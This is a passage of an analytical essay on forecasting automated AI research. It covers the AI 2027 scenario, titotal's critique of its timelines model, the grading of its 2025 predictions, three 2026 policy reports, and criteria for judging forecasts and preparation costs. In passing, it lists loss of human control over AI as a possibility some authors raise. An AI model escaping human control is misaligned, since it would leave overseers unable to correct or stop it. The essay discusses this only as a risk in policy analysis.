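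Sceptics sometimes use such products to dismiss an outcome, which can be a mistake for two reasons. One is that several routes may lead to the same outcome. If companies could automate AI research by three routes, each with a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 70% if the routes are independent. If all three depend on the same thing, such as a supply of chips, the chance is lower, but it can't fall below 33%.

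The other reason is that people often set the conditional probabilities too low. If four difficult steps have already succeeded, AI research is probably easier to automate than it first seemed, so the fifth step deserves a higher probability than it did at the start. Probabilities of 80%, 85%, 90%, 93% and 95% multiply to 54%. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the process. Twelve steps at 90% each give only 28%, even if they describe the same events as the original five.

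These replies support the prediction that someone will automate research, since more routes make that more likely, but they don't make events any more likely to follow one particular account.

### What AI 2027 claimed to be

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known story of this kind. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at every task. The story then splits into a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, threw away a complete version and started again, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

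Unlike Shell's planners, the group said its goal was "predictive accuracy", though it acknowledged that its story was only one of many possible futures. Daniel Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or to prove a point, whereas he was guessing what would actually happen. On a Lawfare podcast he called the work a "scenario forecast" and said the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. An earlier scenario he wrote in 2021 got many things wrong, but it anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

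A scenario forecast is hard to interpret because the reader must work out which parts the writers would bet on. *AI 2027* came with at least three dates for a "superhuman coder", a system that can do all the coding a company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. In the story it arrives in March 2027. One of the group's models, using Eli Lifland's estimates, gave a median of August 2027. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong.

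The group called 2027 the most likely single year, which is a much weaker claim than it sounds. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but a prediction of 2027 still has an 85% chance of being wrong. The year in the title *AI 2027* made it easy to misread the group as confident about that date. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group complained that articles had implied such confidence, and wrote that it "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year".

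The group also warned that its story was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards. The earlier part mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the later part, AI speeds up AI research, and the group thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story. A transition that takes twelve months in the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

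### The dispute over the timelines model

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the calculations behind the superhuman coder date. titotal is a computational physicist who writes under that name. The main target was a curve to which the forecasters gave a weight of 40% to 45%. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6, and infinitely many doublings take

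4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A model that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach that point on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes.

titotal then showed how little the data could say about the choice of curve. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. With six curves, and a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points, the date for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. When two curves fit equally well, the data have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them, and the choice depends on arguments about how AI progress works.

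Some of the problems were in the presentation. The group's preferred model seemed to start from a curve fitted to a research engineering benchmark, but the simulation code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves instead of the fit. A graph that members of the group circulated as the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from the model.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the group accepted several of these points but rejected the verdict. It had paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting the errors they found and making some smaller changes moved the median of the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group agreed that many curves fit the data.

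It stood by the accelerating curve, however, and said the curve should have had even more weight. It argues that long tasks mostly require the same general skills of planning and correcting mistakes. A system that can do a 1,000-year task therefore needs little that is new to do a 2,000-year one, while going from one minute to two may require more specialised knowledge. titotal had doubted this for language models because they learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side had measured how much harder long tasks become for an AI system as their length doubles.

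Corrections moved the median by 27 months, so the original median deserved little confidence. The corrected model still gave a 30% chance, which is too high to ignore, though the doubts about the curve apply to that estimate too. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on such a model and advised them to make plans robust to extreme uncertainty. Lifland agreed with the advice but thought it hard to follow without numbers. Someone who spreads the arrival of AGI evenly over the next 1,000 years and someone who gives some weight to AI executives' short timelines are both extremely uncertain, but only the second has a reason to reconsider an expensive law degree.

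### What a partly correct scenario confirms

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the story with events.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion in June | October |
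| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The group concluded that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. The 65% is an average over categories, which the group used because seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The median over individual predictions was higher, at 84%.

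This choice affects the revised dates. In the story, the transition to superintelligence runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace, it would run from December 2027 to the middle of 2029, and at 84%, from May 2027 to July 2028. After allowing for the slower growth in computing power that it expected, the group estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. When Lifland and colleagues repeated the grading in August 2026, they put the pace at 70% to 90%.

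Rescaling the dates assumes that the scenario is wrong only about timing, and the 2025 results hardly test that assumption. Someone who expected progress to stall in 2027 could have extended the same trends through 2025. If people who believe the scenario gave the events of 2025 a 70% chance and people who doubt it gave them 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.4, which raises a prior of 10% only to about 13%. Some of the successes provide no evidence, such as the description of how companies train models, which the group acknowledged was already true when it published.

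Benchmark forecasts have the same limitation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that someone can expect fast gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off, if they consider benchmarks a poor measure of progress towards it. A correct benchmark forecast therefore does not distinguish that person from someone who expects human-level AI soon.

Predictions on which believers and doubters disagree are more informative, and two of them currently give conflicting evidence. In the story, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. This prediction scored badly in the first grading. According to an exchange at Second Thoughts, that was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting value. By November 2026, the group was reading METR's report on Anthropic as evidence of a factor of 1.7, which is close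 to the prediction if the two figures measure the same thing.

The time-horizon prediction has been less accurate so far. A model trajectory that matches the story reaches an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's chart put Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours in the spring. Reaching 120 hours by December would take almost five doublings, one every seven or eight weeks, while the recent trend is about one every four months. If both patterns hold, the story will have been roughly right about the speedup but wrong about how capable AI had to be to cause it.

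### Forecasts and possibilities in three 2026 documents

Most writing about automated AI research mixes forecasts with possibilities, often in the same sentence. Chan and colleagues forecast that AI is "on track" to take over most AI research within a few years, with no percentage and only a loose date, then add "and possibly all of it", which is a possibility. They project from METR's trend since 2024 that months-long research projects will be automated by mid-2028, and they call this projection tentative. They say only that an intelligence explosion "could" follow, and acknowledge that one is hard to define precisely.

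The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious about pace. It treats a slowdown, progress at the current rate and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030. This resembles Shell's practice. A government can test its plans against the three futures, but nobody will be able to score the range as a forecast, because almost any outcome falls within it. Bengio is also one of Chan's co-authors, so the firmer wording of Chan's paper doesn't necessarily reflect a different group of experts.

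In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) sort their claims by the strength of the evidence. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, and expect the underlying abilities to keep rising quickly. They consider the effect on the pace of AI progress less well understood, and allow that full automation might only keep the current trend going.

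| | Forecasts | Projections | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI does most AI research within a few years | AI can complete months-long projects by mid-2028, if the recent trend continues | Full automation within a few years; an intelligence explosion; loss of human control |
| International AI Safety Report | None about the pace of progress | None compared here | Slower, steady or much faster progress by 2030 |
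| Fist and colleagues | AI's research abilities keep rising quickly | AI does over 99% of research tasks by 2032, if a simple METR model holds | A sharp acceleration; serious risks from it |

Even the projections start from different readings of the same source. Fist and colleagues cite METR's January 2026 update for a time horizon that doubles roughly every seven months, while Chan and colleagues cite it for one that doubles about every three. Over three years, the first rate implies 35-fold growth and the second 4,096-fold growth.

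### Four questions to ask of a claim

A reader can sort any such claim by asking:

1. Is the outcome defined?
2. Is there a date and a probability?
3. Are the conditions stated?
4. What observation would lower the probability?

*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, illustrates the first two. Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". The grader called this mostly false but hard to evaluate, because AI systems are so much better at some things than at others. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, and people can learn from the error.

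Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is an example of a confident claim. The date is fairly clear, and Redwood Research supplied a testable definition, but Redwood found the intended probability unclear. Some of Anthropic's wording, such as "we expect", suggests more than 50%. The prediction may also assume that nobody slows down, which matters because Anthropic itself later delayed a training run.

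Redwood Research's own forecast helps answer the fourth question. It expected that by early 2027 AI might make research engineering about twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not on tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. If AI has advanced no further than that by then, Anthropic was wrong. Redwood Research expected this to be clear by the middle of 2027.

On the sceptical side, the blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will be "still not meaningfully self-improving". The prediction has a date, and its author published it in order to be held to it. But "meaningfully" is so vague that the author could accept METR's best guess, that AI caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic, and still claim to be right. The prediction has no probability. It also has no condition, so a legal pause on AI development could make it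 come true for reasons unrelated to the limits of AI.

A repaired version might read: "If no law pauses AI development, there is a 70% chance that no independent assessment published by the end of 2027 will find that AI alone has tripled the pace of progress at a leading company." (The 70% is invented.) An estimate in mid-2027 that AI had made progress 2.5 times as fast would lower that probability. Gary Marcus came closer to this standard when he predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a named list by the end of 2025. His prediction had a threshold and a date and lacked only a probability.

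### Preparing for events that may not happen

A claim that doesn't answer these questions well is a poor forecast, but the event it describes may still deserve preparation. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, while legal and physical safeguards can take years to build. Governments would therefore have to prepare these safeguards early and activate them as evidence arrives. Fist and colleagues add that preparation reduces the risk of a badly reasoned reaction to disruption, such as broad bans on new data centres.

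The arithmetic behind this argument is simple. Preparation is worth its cost if

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share of it prevented > cost.

Fist and colleagues want $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Suppose, using invented figures, that this would prevent 1% of the damage from an AI disaster costing $100 billion. The money would be well spent if the disaster had at least an 8.4% chance of happening each year. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, a yearly chance of 0.084% would be enough.

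The argument is flawed because, as the second figure also shows, an advocate can justify any expense at any probability by imagining a large enough disaster, and evidence no longer matters. The same reasoning can support opposite policies, depending on which scenario the advocate chooses. Chan and colleagues describe a future in which people lose control of AI, which seems to call for slowing down, and another in which a state turns a small lead into a decisive one, which gives its rivals a reason to speed up.

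Part of the answer is to count the harm a measure might do as carefully as the harm it might prevent. Slower AI progress could delay new medicines. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research might use it against every company except a favoured one. When a measure might cause an unlikely disaster as well as prevent one, making either disaster larger is no longer enough to decide whether to adopt the measure.

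Fist and colleagues limit the argument further, to policies that address serious and irreversible harms, barely slow the spread of existing AI, and have benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. The policies should also not disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator likely to be misused. Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics easily qualify, because they would be useful even if AI progress stopped. An immediate halt to AI development would not qualify, so its supporters need a well-founded probability of serious harm, not just a frightening scenario.

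These criteria work only if people apply them strictly. The 23 recommendations that Fist and colleagues call "low-regret" include tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Such controls reduce manufacturers' sales, may provoke retaliation, and could make it harder to agree with China on a common pace. They may still be worth having, but anyone who calls them low-regret is forecasting how much harm they will do, and should support that forecast like any other.
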